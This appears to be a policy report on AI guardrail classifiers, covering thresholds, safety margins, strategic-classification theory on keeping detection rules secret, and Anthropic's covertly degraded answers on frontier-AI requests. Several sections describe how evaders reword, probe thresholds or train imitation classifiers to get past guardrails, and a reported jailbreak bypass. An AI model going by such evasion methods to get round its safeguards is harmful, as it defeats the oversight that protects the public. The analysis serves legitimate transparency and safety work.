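# Explaining AI guardrail decisions to users and auditing the companies that run them, while detection rules stay private

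## How a guardrail acts, and who needs an account of it

AI guardrails are automated checks around an AI model that can stop or change its answers. Most are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into what a company allows and what it doesn't. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, run guardrails on requests about cybersecurity and biology. Knowledge that helps a hospital patch its network or a laboratory make a vaccine can also help someone attack the network or grow the pathogen. An intervention is anything a guardrail does to a request or an account, such as blocking the request, delaying it, passing it to a weaker model or restricting the account behind it.

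In this report, "operator" means the company that runs the guardrail and decides when it acts. Some AI companies use the word for the business customers who build products on their models. Those businesses are called "deployers" here, and they stand between the operator and the person typing.

A guardrail also differs from a model's own refusal, which comes from the model's training. Anthropic lists the two separately for developers because a classifier's refusal carries a special marker, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. A cloud host can add its own check, so two companies can screen the same request. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google screens requests to the Claude models it hosts for images of child sexual abuse, separately from Anthropic's filters.

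### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacology student attaches lecture notes and asks Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, how a toxin in snake venom lowers blood pressure. Anthropic's classifiers run on every request to this model and cover everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, connected services, web search results and files alongside the latest message. A paragraph in the lecture notes can therefore set off the guardrail even if the student's question would not.

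The classifiers then produce a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how this worked on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (The classifiers on Fable 5.1 may differ.) The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can run on all traffic. It updates its score as the answer grows and averages over recent words, so that a single alarming term does not end a harmless answer. When the score passes a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two results:

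final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is high enough, the guardrail acts. In a trial on live traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Roughly one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only passes exchanges on for further checking.

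Someone has to choose the thresholds. For an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the second threshold so that the classifier, working alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the first so that it would catch the vast majority of attacks from their past tests. The second threshold therefore depended on how many refusals they would accept, which they could not have worked out from a definition of harm.

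If the student's exchange stays under the line, Fable 5.1 answers. If it crosses the line on biology, Anthropic reruns the request on a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 5, shows a notice of the switch and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus 5 until the student switches back, which may set off the guardrail again because the original question is still in the conversation. Offensive cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 fall back to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, with no fallback, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If a score crosses the line partway through an answer, the guardrail cuts the text off, and *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, tells them to discard the fragment.

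OpenAI relies more on delay and on the account's history. According to its description of safety checks for developers, it may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, then either start sending the answer or withhold it. If a business customer's traffic repeatedly hits high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, it ends the customer's access to the model. In early 2026 the company rerouted suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a move from checks on accounts to checks on single requests in most cases. But for its newer model Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter treatment of accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, so identical requests can be handled differently depending on who sends them.

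### Errors, and the safety margin

The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so every threshold produces mistakes. A false positive is a harmless request that the guardrail acts on, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. To reduce both, the operator needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

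A company and its users can disagree about whether a guardrail blocked something harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and the scope for Fable 5 deliberately includes dual-use research, meaning work that could serve good or harmful ends. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a pathogen, the company may therefore record a correct detection even though the researcher considers the block wrongful.

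An operator that considers one error far worse than the other will shift the threshold on purpose. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the loss from letting a harmful request through and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected loss when pL > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + L). In an invented example where the operator judges L to be 999 times B, the threshold is p = 0.001, and 999 of every 1,000 requests exactly at that threshold are harmless. An operator can therefore block requests that it believes are probably harmless without being inconsistent.

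Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government placed export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, the company explained its reasoning in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones. They also block a further band of requests, the safety margin, that Anthropic knows are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

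One reason was that classifiers miss some harmful requests, and drawing the line so that it also blocks many harmless ones leaves a margin for error. Another was jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get past safeguards. Many unlock only one narrow behaviour, and someone who gets just past the line reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic also gave a commercial and practical reason for biology, where it had launched the model with almost all queries blocked. It wrote that waiting for finer classifiers would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months.

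In the Amazon case, the margin worked, and Anthropic then widened it. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, so by its account the bypass had reached only the margin. The company did this testing itself, when it badly needed the controls removed. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that this would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

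This inconvenienced users. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. (That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered more ground.) Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called the interventions a major criticism among developers, and quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. Its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Neither percentage measures how many harmless requests still trigger the guardrail, which can only be calculated from error rates and base rates.

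### Four things that people call "the rules"

A blocked user who asks to see the rules could be asking for any of four things, and an operator can disclose one without the others.

The published policy is open to everyone and states what people may and may not do with the model. The guardrail is separate and can change while the policy stays the same. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals gives approved customers classifiers that block less, but the usage policy "still applies in full".

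A harm category names the area in which a guardrail acted. Anthropic uses five in its messages to developers: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and a general class for other parts of its usage policy. Sometimes a message gives no category because the refusal fits none of the named ones. Even when a category is given, it doesn't explain why one request about snake venom was refused and another was not.

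The detection logic is everything that determines whether the guardrail acts: the features it picks up, the weights, the thresholds, the training examples and the detailed rules behind them. Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a set of rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Parts of the detection logic can be public. For example, Cunningham and colleagues published the weights 0.55 and 0.45, which are of little use without the scores they multiply.

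The last part is the record of a single decision, which on Anthropic's developer platform includes a message ID, the category, a short explanation and the name of the model that answered. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks users who report repeated mistakes to send the exact safety message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, and the request ID if they have it. Neither list includes the score. An operator's internal record could presumably include both the score and the version of the classifier running at the time, and a reviewer would need both to reconstruct the decision.

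### Who asks for what

The user wants to know what happened, whether they are in trouble and what to do next. OpenAI answers the second question by saying that a notice of an additional check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. Users who are told less have to guess. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter claims to have lost a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of security specialists, which contained phrases like "exploit development". With only the label "Cyber Abuse" as an explanation, the recruiter guessed that a classifier had made a mistake. The story is unverified, and the guess may be wrong.

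Deployers need a signal that software can read. Anthropic's platform returns a refusal as a technically successful response with "refusal" in the stop-reason field, so monitoring that watches for errors will miss it. Anthropic warns developers that the wording of the explanation can change, and tells them to display it rather than write code that depends on it. OpenAI uses an error code, "cyber_policy", which can appear partway through an answer. Deployers also need to know which of their customers caused the problem. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a deployer attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access.

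An auditor, meaning an independent person or body that checks the operator's claims, needs evidence of how often the guardrail stops harmless work, whose work it stops, and whether it follows the published policy. Outside testing so far has mostly examined resistance to misuse. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That finding concerns false negatives, meaning harmful requests that the guardrail lets through, and a guardrail that blocked every request would also pass such a test.

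The public, including people who never use these models, needs grounds for trusting that an operator uses this power for the purposes it gives, and those grounds are not obvious. One of Anthropic's five categories covers help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict, so the same system that guards against bioweapons also protects a business interest. Anthropic also ran one of Fable 5's safeguards without telling the users it affected, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff", as LeoDex reported in *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*.

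### The same sentence for two readers

These demands are hard to meet because attackers read the answers too. A notice might read, "We stopped this request because it asked for working attack code. A description of the flaw would have been fine." A defender who needed only the description then asks for it and continues working, but an attacker learns that the code triggered the block and tries to get it in smaller pieces or under another name. The operator often cannot tell which of them it is writing to.

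After a guardrail stops a request, an honest user changes what they are asking for, whereas an evader keeps the same goal and changes how the request looks to the classifier. An explanation therefore helps honest users most when it describes work the operator permits, and evaders most when it describes the signals the classifier responds to. Many useful explanations describe some of both. OpenAI advises stopped users to narrow the request, aim at a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they do not need, but adds that changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if the user changes the substance of the request, which a classifier has to detect from the wording.

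A wide safety margin makes the conflict worse. More honest people get the notice, and for many of them the most accurate explanation would be that their request was probably harmless and fell just inside the margin. An evader who received the same explanation would learn how close the line was.

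## Deciding what has to stay secret

Operators usually say they withhold their detection rules because people who knew them would get around them. How much secrecy helps depends on what evaders can change about a request, what they give up to change it, and how much they would find out about the rules anyway. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, studies these questions by modeling people who change the information a classifier uses in order to get a better result. The usual example is a loan applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise their score under the bank's formula, without becoming any more likely to repay.

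The standard model is a game with two moves. A bank commits to a lending rule, and each applicant, knowing the rule, changes their details if approval is worth more to them than the effort or money the change takes. The bank wants the rule that makes the fewest mistakes about who would repay once applicants have made their changes. It cannot choose that rule from past data alone, because the rule changes how future applicants present themselves. A guardrail fits the same model, except that the user wants a low score instead of a high one.

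### What a hidden threshold buys

Suppose a guardrail gives every request a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.7 or more. Evaders can lower their score by up to 0.2 by rewording. While the threshold is hidden, few of them know how much they need to lower it, and rewording has a drawback because a vaguer request gets a vaguer answer. Once the operator publishes the threshold, an evader whose plain request would score 0.85 knows that lowering it to 0.69 is enough. To catch everyone whose original request would have scored 0.7 or more, the operator now has to block everything that scores 0.5 or more.

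If the guardrail receives 100,000 harmless requests and 1% of them score between 0.5 and 0.7, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 1,000 false positives. If the change also stops 20 evaders who would have stayed below the published threshold, the operator blocks 50 more harmless requests for each evader it stops. By the expected-loss rule in the previous section, that is worth doing only if letting one harmful request through is more than 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

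The figure of 1,000 is based on the assumption that harmless users don't reword their requests to lower their scores. If they could also lower their scores by 0.2, all of them would get below 0.5, while the evaders who started at 0.7 or above would not. The guardrail would then sort people exactly as it did before publication, and the only burden on harmless users would be the effort of rewording. The theory's gaming-resistant classifiers work this way, with a stricter threshold that qualified people are expected to make the effort to meet. A security professional who uses the tool daily might manage this, but a student who asks one question probably won't.

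A secret threshold also protects less than it seems to. If rewording has no downside for an evader, they will lower their score by the full 0.2 every time, without needing to know the threshold. An evader who wants to reword as little as possible can make a small change, see whether the guardrail blocks the request and try again. In both cases, the evader mainly needs to know which changes lower the score, and that depends on the features the classifier picks up. Keeping the threshold secret therefore does little more than slow down people who already know those features.

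### People who work out the rule from each other

People try to work out rules that are kept secret. Advice on improving credit scores is plentiful online even though the scoring formulas are secret, and a project in Germany collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score. The 2016 paper that set out the standard model of strategic classification warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its outcomes.

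Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens to a bank that expects gaming, builds a rule to withstand it and then keeps the rule secret. Each applicant sees the details and outcomes of some other people, estimates the rule from them and adjusts to the estimate. The cost to the bank is the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their estimate − error rate when they respond to the real rule

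If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

A small error in the estimate can have a large effect. Suppose a bank requires a score of 0.7 and expects qualified applicants who start at 0.5 or above to reach it, because applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.2. If they all believe the threshold is 0.69, those below 0.69 stop when they reach it, and those already between 0.69 and 0.7 don't move. The bank then rejects everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.7, although the estimate was only 0.01 too low. If they believe the threshold is 0.71, only those who started between 0.5 and 0.51 lose out, because they think they can't reach it. Underestimates do more harm because applicants stop raising their scores once they think they will pass, which leaves them just below the real threshold.

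Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, by simulating how applicants would respond. When each applicant had seen only a few other cases, secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 observed cases, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The simulation also used Prosper's social network, and applicants with few connections did worst. One applicant would have got a loan if she had changed nothing, but the bank had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she altered her details and the bank rejected her. Guardrail users probably differ in the same way, because a student working alone can't compare notes on what gets through as researchers in a large laboratory can.

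Keeping the rule secret must increase the bank's errors when the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. But in one artificial population with two overlapping groups, secrecy reduced the bank's errors.

Guardrail operators may still have reason to keep their rules secret. The paper proves that hiding a given rule can only turn acceptances into rejections, for honest and dishonest people alike. Accuracy counts wrongful blocks and missed attacks equally, but an operator may not. If secrecy blocks 100 more harmless requests and one more attack, accuracy falls, but an operator that considers a missed attack 999 times worse than a wrongful block is still better off keeping the rule secret.

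The comparison also keeps the rule fixed, so the bank sets its bar for people who know the rule and then doesn't tell them. In the threshold example, the only benefit of hiding the rule is that the operator can stay at 0.7. The result therefore matters most for an operator that blocks from 0.5 because it expects evaders to find the line, but tells harmless users nothing to help them avoid it. Anthropic's wide safety margin around Fable 5 comes close to this, since one reason for the margin was that people would get past the line.

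Loan applicants in the model also apply only once, whereas a determined attacker learns something from each block and tries again. The attacker's estimate improves with every attempt, so the extra rejections of attackers should become rarer over time. Honest users who give up after one or two blocks don't benefit from this learning.

### Rules that change

Operators also retrain their guardrails, so users may follow a rule that no longer applies. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who know every past rule but not the current one. These people respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which the most recent has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember. When it is close to 0, they respond almost entirely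 to the most recent rule, and when it is close to 1, they weight all past rules nearly equally.

Hiding the current rule instead of announcing it can multiply the number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. People respond to an average of past rules, so when the decision-maker switches to a better rule, people keep following the old one until the new one has been in force long enough to dominate the average. The factor of 10 is a rough worst-case figure, not a forecast. The paper's algorithm, for example, waits for 12 mistakes before each update when γ is 0.9.

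A second factor, which the paper calls k_in, is the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same input. People who estimate the rule poorly may alter their details even when it can't help them, and the decision-maker then can't tell what their original details were. The proven upper limit is the product of the two factors, although it never exceeds the order of the number of candidate rules. Shao and colleagues show that each factor is unavoidable in some cases. For written requests k_in would be enormous, because people can reword many different requests into the same bland sentence, so the worst-case bound would give an operator little guidance.

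The model's other assumptions fit universities that publish last year's admission cutoffs better than they fit guardrails. They require some candidate rule to be perfect, but the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. They also require the decision-maker to use no randomness and to learn the right answer after every decision, but an operator that blocks a request about growing a virus rarely finds out what the sender intended.

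An operator also benefits when attackers rely on outdated knowledge. In the construction that proves the 1/(1 − γ) factor, however, the mistakes fall on people who qualify under the new rule but still follow the old one. A biologist is in the same position if she learned in June that Fable 5 blocked almost everything in her field and still avoids it after the August update, which allows much more of her work. An operator can prevent this by announcing changes in what it permits, without revealing the classifier.

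### Two results about openness

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measures the effect of openness by dividing the designer's error when the algorithm is public by the designer's error when nobody games it. In one of its examples, a professor writes a recommendation letter and wants the student to look somewhat better than they are. The professor limits the exaggeration to protect their credibility, and the hiring committee discounts the letter because it knows that letters are inflated. As an illustration of the formula, if the professor's bias varies as much as the students' quality and is unrelated to it, the professor adds about 62% of the bias to the letter. A committee that sorts candidates into two groups then makes about 1.5 times the squared error it would make with honest letters.

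This ratio can't show that secrecy fails, because its definition assumes that secrecy stops all gaming. Yet the loan applicants in the previous model gamed a rule they could not see. The other assumptions don't fit attackers either. An attacker with a new account has no credibility to lose, so nothing limits how much they exaggerate, and an operator has no reliable sample of successful deceptions to estimate how much to discount their claims. The price of transparency therefore describes people who stretch the truth, such as a user who overstates their professional experience, better than it describes someone determined to get a forbidden answer.

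Another possible defence is to keep several classifiers and choose one at random for each request. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that revealing the choice can be better than keeping it secret. If people know only the probabilities when they decide how to present themselves, there are cases in which the decision-maker makes at least Δ/4 times as many mistakes as the best single rule would have made, where Δ is the largest number of alternative presentations open to anyone. With 100 alternatives, that is at least 25 times as many. If the decision-maker instead draws a rule and shows it to the person before they respond, its excess mistakes over the best single rule grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average excess shrinks towards zero.

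According to the paper, the result holds because the decision-maker can predict how people will respond to a rule they know, and because its interests partly match theirs. Against opponents whose interests are wholly opposed, the paper says that hiding the random draw helps more. Even in the favourable arrangement, an adversary chooses which person turns up next and must do so before the draw. A determined attacker acts as both the adversary and the person, picking the request and disguising it. Showing the attacker the draw therefore reveals information that the adversary in the paper's model does not have when choosing.

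The faster algorithms that Ahmadi and colleagues designed would be unusable for another reason. They approve everybody at random moments, so nobody has a reason to disguise anything and the decision-maker can observe people as they are. A lender could perhaps afford an occasional round of bad loans, but an AI operator can't briefly answer every question about pathogens to see who asks. The paper also has a slower algorithm that avoids this.

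In these models, openness helps when the decision-maker would gladly give people what they want if it could recognise them. Most people whom a guardrail stops are in that position, including the vaccine researcher whose work falls inside the safety margin, but the same classifier also screens attackers, who are not. An operator can still separate the parts of its detection logic that honest people could use from the parts that mainly help attackers.

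### Kerckhoffs's principle and the learned classifier

Cryptographers have dealt with a similar problem since the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Many people have to know the design, and replacing it is slow and expensive, while the key is short and random and its owner can replace it in seconds. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its flaws before an enemy uses them.

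For a guardrail, the architecture and training method correspond to the design, and the learned weights correspond to the key. Part of the principle carries over well, because an attacker who has read Cunningham and colleagues' description of Anthropic's two-stage system still can't calculate a request's score without the classifiers' weights.

But learned weights make a poor key. Nobody can derive a random key from the design of a cipher, whereas a classifier's weights come from patterns in its training data. Someone who trains a different classifier on similar data will get a roughly similar boundary and can practise against the copy. A good cipher doesn't reveal its key however many messages an enemy intercepts, while every decision by a guardrail reveals which side of the line a request fell on. (How much repeated explanations add to this is a matter for a later section.)

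Replacing a classifier's weights also achieves less than replacing a cryptographic key. Retraining takes new data and testing, and if the new classifier enforces the same policy, it will probably share some of the old one's blind spots. Every classifier has false negatives, so an attacker who knows nothing about the system can still get through by luck.

A guardrail therefore meets Kerckhoffs's principle only in part, but an operator can still use the principle as a test. The operator can give its testers the full design, withhold only the weights, and measure how much protection is left. If a guardrail works only while nobody knows that it looks for a particular phrase, the rule is weak, and the operator should plan to replace it before somebody discovers it. Anthropic has similarly accepted that safeguards users can see must be more robust than hidden ones.

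### Testing each item

An operator that wants to withhold information should be able to answer four questions. What would disclosure give an honest user? What would it give an evader? How soon would evaders learn the information anyway? Is the operator withholding it for safety or for commercial reasons? The table applies these questions to the parts of a typical guardrail. The answers are judgements, and an operator with evidence about its own attackers might reach different ones.

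| Item | Honest user gains | Evader gains | How soon it would leak | Reason to withhold | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Knows what the operator allows | Almost nothing | Already public | None | Publish |
| Harm category | Knows which part of the request to reconsider | Learns which classifier acted | Almost at once, since evaders know what they asked for | Rarely a good one | Tell the affected user |
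| Examples | Sees what permitted work looks like | Little from clear cases, much from cases near the line | Gradually, as users compare results | Safety, for cases near the line and for training data | Publish clear cases |
| Features | Little, unless the feature is part of the task | Learns which changes lower the score | Gradually, through trial and shared prompts | Safety | Publish those that are hard to fake |
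| Thresholds | Little without a score | Learns how far to move, if scores are visible | Roughly, after repeated attempts | Safety | Withhold the number, publish error rates |
| Weights | Nothing usable | Can practise privately without limit | Through theft, or roughly through imitation | Safety and commerce | Withhold |
| Test sets | Evidence for the operator's claims | Attacks that still work | Slowly | Mostly safety | Publish harmless cases, withhold working attacks |

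Features are the hardest item to decide on because they differ so much. Akyol and colleagues retell an example from the 2016 paper on strategic classification. The number of books in a family's home predicts a child's success at school quite well, but if a school announced that it would count books, parents would soon buy more. The count would then stop being a good predictor, because parents can easily add books without making the child a better student. A guardrail relies on similar features if its score drops when a request mentions a university or is written in a less common language. Publishing those features would help evaders and give honest users no information they should act on.

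Other features are safer to publish because an evader can't change them without giving something up. One example is the line between describing a flaw and providing working attack code, because a person who stays within it is no longer asking for the code. To catch people who ask for the code in pieces, the operator also needs a guardrail that checks the whole conversation.

An operator can write a dozen clear examples for the public, such as a permitted question about how a vaccine works and a blocked request for a method of making a virus spread more easily. Releasing real training examples is riskier because they may contain dangerous material or text from users, and a large enough collection would let an evader train a good copy of the classifier. Pairs of nearly identical requests, one permitted and one blocked, would help honest users most, but they would also show an evader most precisely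 where the line is.

A threshold such as 0.7 is useful only to someone who can see the score of their own request or has built a good imitation of the classifier, so an operator that publishes thresholds should be especially careful about showing scores. An error rate is more informative for most purposes. Outsiders can tell from the 0.1% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues chose for their second classifier roughly how often it would interrupt ordinary use, but an evader can't learn from it which requests would get through.

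Apart from safety and commercial concerns, a test set may need to stay private to keep its results accurate. If a company trains its classifier on a published test, deliberately or by accident, later results on that test will overstate how well the classifier works. An operator can avoid this by keeping the current set private and publishing it once a new one replaces it. By then the guardrail may block many of the old attacks, and the operator would need to withhold only the attacks that still work and those whose content is dangerous in itself.

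Leaks also limit how long secrecy is useful. If evaders are likely to learn a feature within three months, withholding it for a year keeps it secret mainly from honest users for the last nine, because they don't go looking. An operator could set a review date for each withheld item and look for signs that evaders already know it, such as prompts on public forums that avoid exactly that feature. If evaders do know it, the operator gains little by withholding it and should change the classifier.

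Commercial reasons for secrecy need separate treatment. A company that has paid to train a classifier can reasonably keep the weights from its competitors, but contracts and lawsuits can also protect it against competitors, while neither will stop an attacker. The possible harm also differs in size. In Anthropic's category for help with competing AI models, much of the loss from an evasion may be commercial. Treating a missed request as hundreds of times worse than a wrongful block might be defensible for pathogens, but it would be hard to defend for this category. The operator would need to justify a wide margin and secret features here without relying on the risk from pathogens.

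## Telling the user that the guardrail acted

An operator can keep its detection logic secret and still tell users when a guardrail acts on their requests. In June 2026 Anthropic decided not to tell users when a guardrail acted on requests for help building competing AI models, then reversed the decision within two days. A covert intervention is one that the operator hides from the affected user. Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because the company announced the policy in advance and later explained why it had chosen it.

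### The hidden limit in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it announced that three kinds of request would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model on them). Anthropic wrote that users would "be informed whenever this occurs".

The announcement left out a fourth kind. On page 13 of the system card, the document of test results and safety disclosures that came with the release, Anthropic wrote that it would also limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic gave as examples pipelines for the first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.)

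For these requests, Fable 5 would give a deliberately worse answer without telling the user or handing over to another model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* quotes the three methods Anthropic named for doing this. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights, which the operator could switch on for flagged requests.

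*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still have met the safeguard often. If they sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). Companies that build AI models probably send far more than the average, which would lower that percentage.

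Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly released models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the limit itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, so AI would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

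The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. By June 11 Anthropic had rewritten the relevant passages of its *System Card* (2026), and the changelog at the front records the change.

The limit stayed in place, so the reversal addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

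### Why an operator might hide a guardrail

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement that Willison reproduced. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An operator can aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let Anthropic release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. A visible fallback lets an evader reword a request until the notice disappears, so the operator has to block a wider range of requests, which added 1,000 false positives in the previous section's example. If the operator weakens the answer without a notice, the evader gets a plausible answer and doesn't know whether to try again. A visible safeguard may therefore affect more harmless users than a hidden one, although it does less harm to each of them.

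An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The revised system card does not report what share of traffic the visible version of the safeguard affected, so readers cannot tell from it whether that share exceeded the 0.03% first estimated.

Later evidence suggests that any rise may not have lasted. Anthropic's developer guide lists AI development among the three categories in which the company measured "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026, which is why it bills for those refusals. This is the company's own measurement, and the volume could be low despite a high error rate if few people send such requests. Anthropic may also count only requests outside the classifier's intended scope, as it did for biology. Still, by Anthropic's account, the safeguard it hid in June to keep it narrow was visible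 and fairly narrow three months later.

Hiding the safeguard would also have been least effective against the companies Anthropic was most worried about. A company that trains frontier models measures how fast its training code runs and can compare Fable 5's suggestions with those of its own engineers or another model. Since Anthropic had published the policy, the company would have known to check. A graduate student who asks for help with the same kind of code has less to compare the answer with and is more likely to accept a weakened one.

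### The costs of not telling

A researcher who gets a weakened answer may publish a false result in good faith. If she asks Fable 5 to write code for two training methods she wants to compare, and the safeguard weakens the code for one, the other method looks better than it is. An open refusal would have delayed her, but she would have known to write the code herself or use a different model. A Reddit user quoted by Gizmodo accepted that Anthropic could refuse requests, but described the hidden version as "taking your money and poisoning your code base". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported similar worries about academic research. People testing Fable 5 itself would have had the same problem, because a low score on AI engineering could come from the model or the safeguard.

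Doubt also spreads to answers that the safeguard never touched. In an invented example, an engineer works on training systems, and the safeguard weakens 5% of the answers she receives. Of the other 95%, one in ten is poor for ordinary reasons:

share of poor answers caused by the safeguard = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34

About a third of the poor answers the user gets are deliberate, but she can't tell which ones, so she has to treat every one as possible sabotage. If the operator labelled its interventions, she could handle ordinary mistakes as she always had, by asking again or correcting the code.

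Someone who doesn't know that a guardrail acted can't report a mistake or use any legal right to an explanation. The operator also loses the reports that could reveal its mistakes. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have rested entirely on its own checks, because no wrongly affected user could have reported a counterexample.

Secrecy also made Anthropic's motives harder to judge. The company gave several reasons for the limit. Its terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, and it was concerned that Claude might speed up other developers whose safeguards did not match the risks of their models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also reported that Anthropic wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips, a national security reason. The system card, meanwhile, discusses the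 original version under a heading that calls it "competitive use safeguards".

A company can hold all these motives at once. A LessWrong post, also called *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, whether the motive is safety, competition or a mixture, but calls doing so covertly a serious mistake. Visible notices can't reveal a motive either, but they let blocked users compare cases. If the notices often appeared on small academic projects that posed no risk and broke no terms, outsiders could point this out and ask Anthropic to explain.

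### Notices that arrive late

In early 2026, OpenAI also began rerouting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2 before it had finished building the notices. At first, only the latest test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about the switch. OpenAI said that its other clients would support the message "in the next few days". Until then, those clients didn't tell users when they had been rerouted, although the API request logs named the model that had responded.

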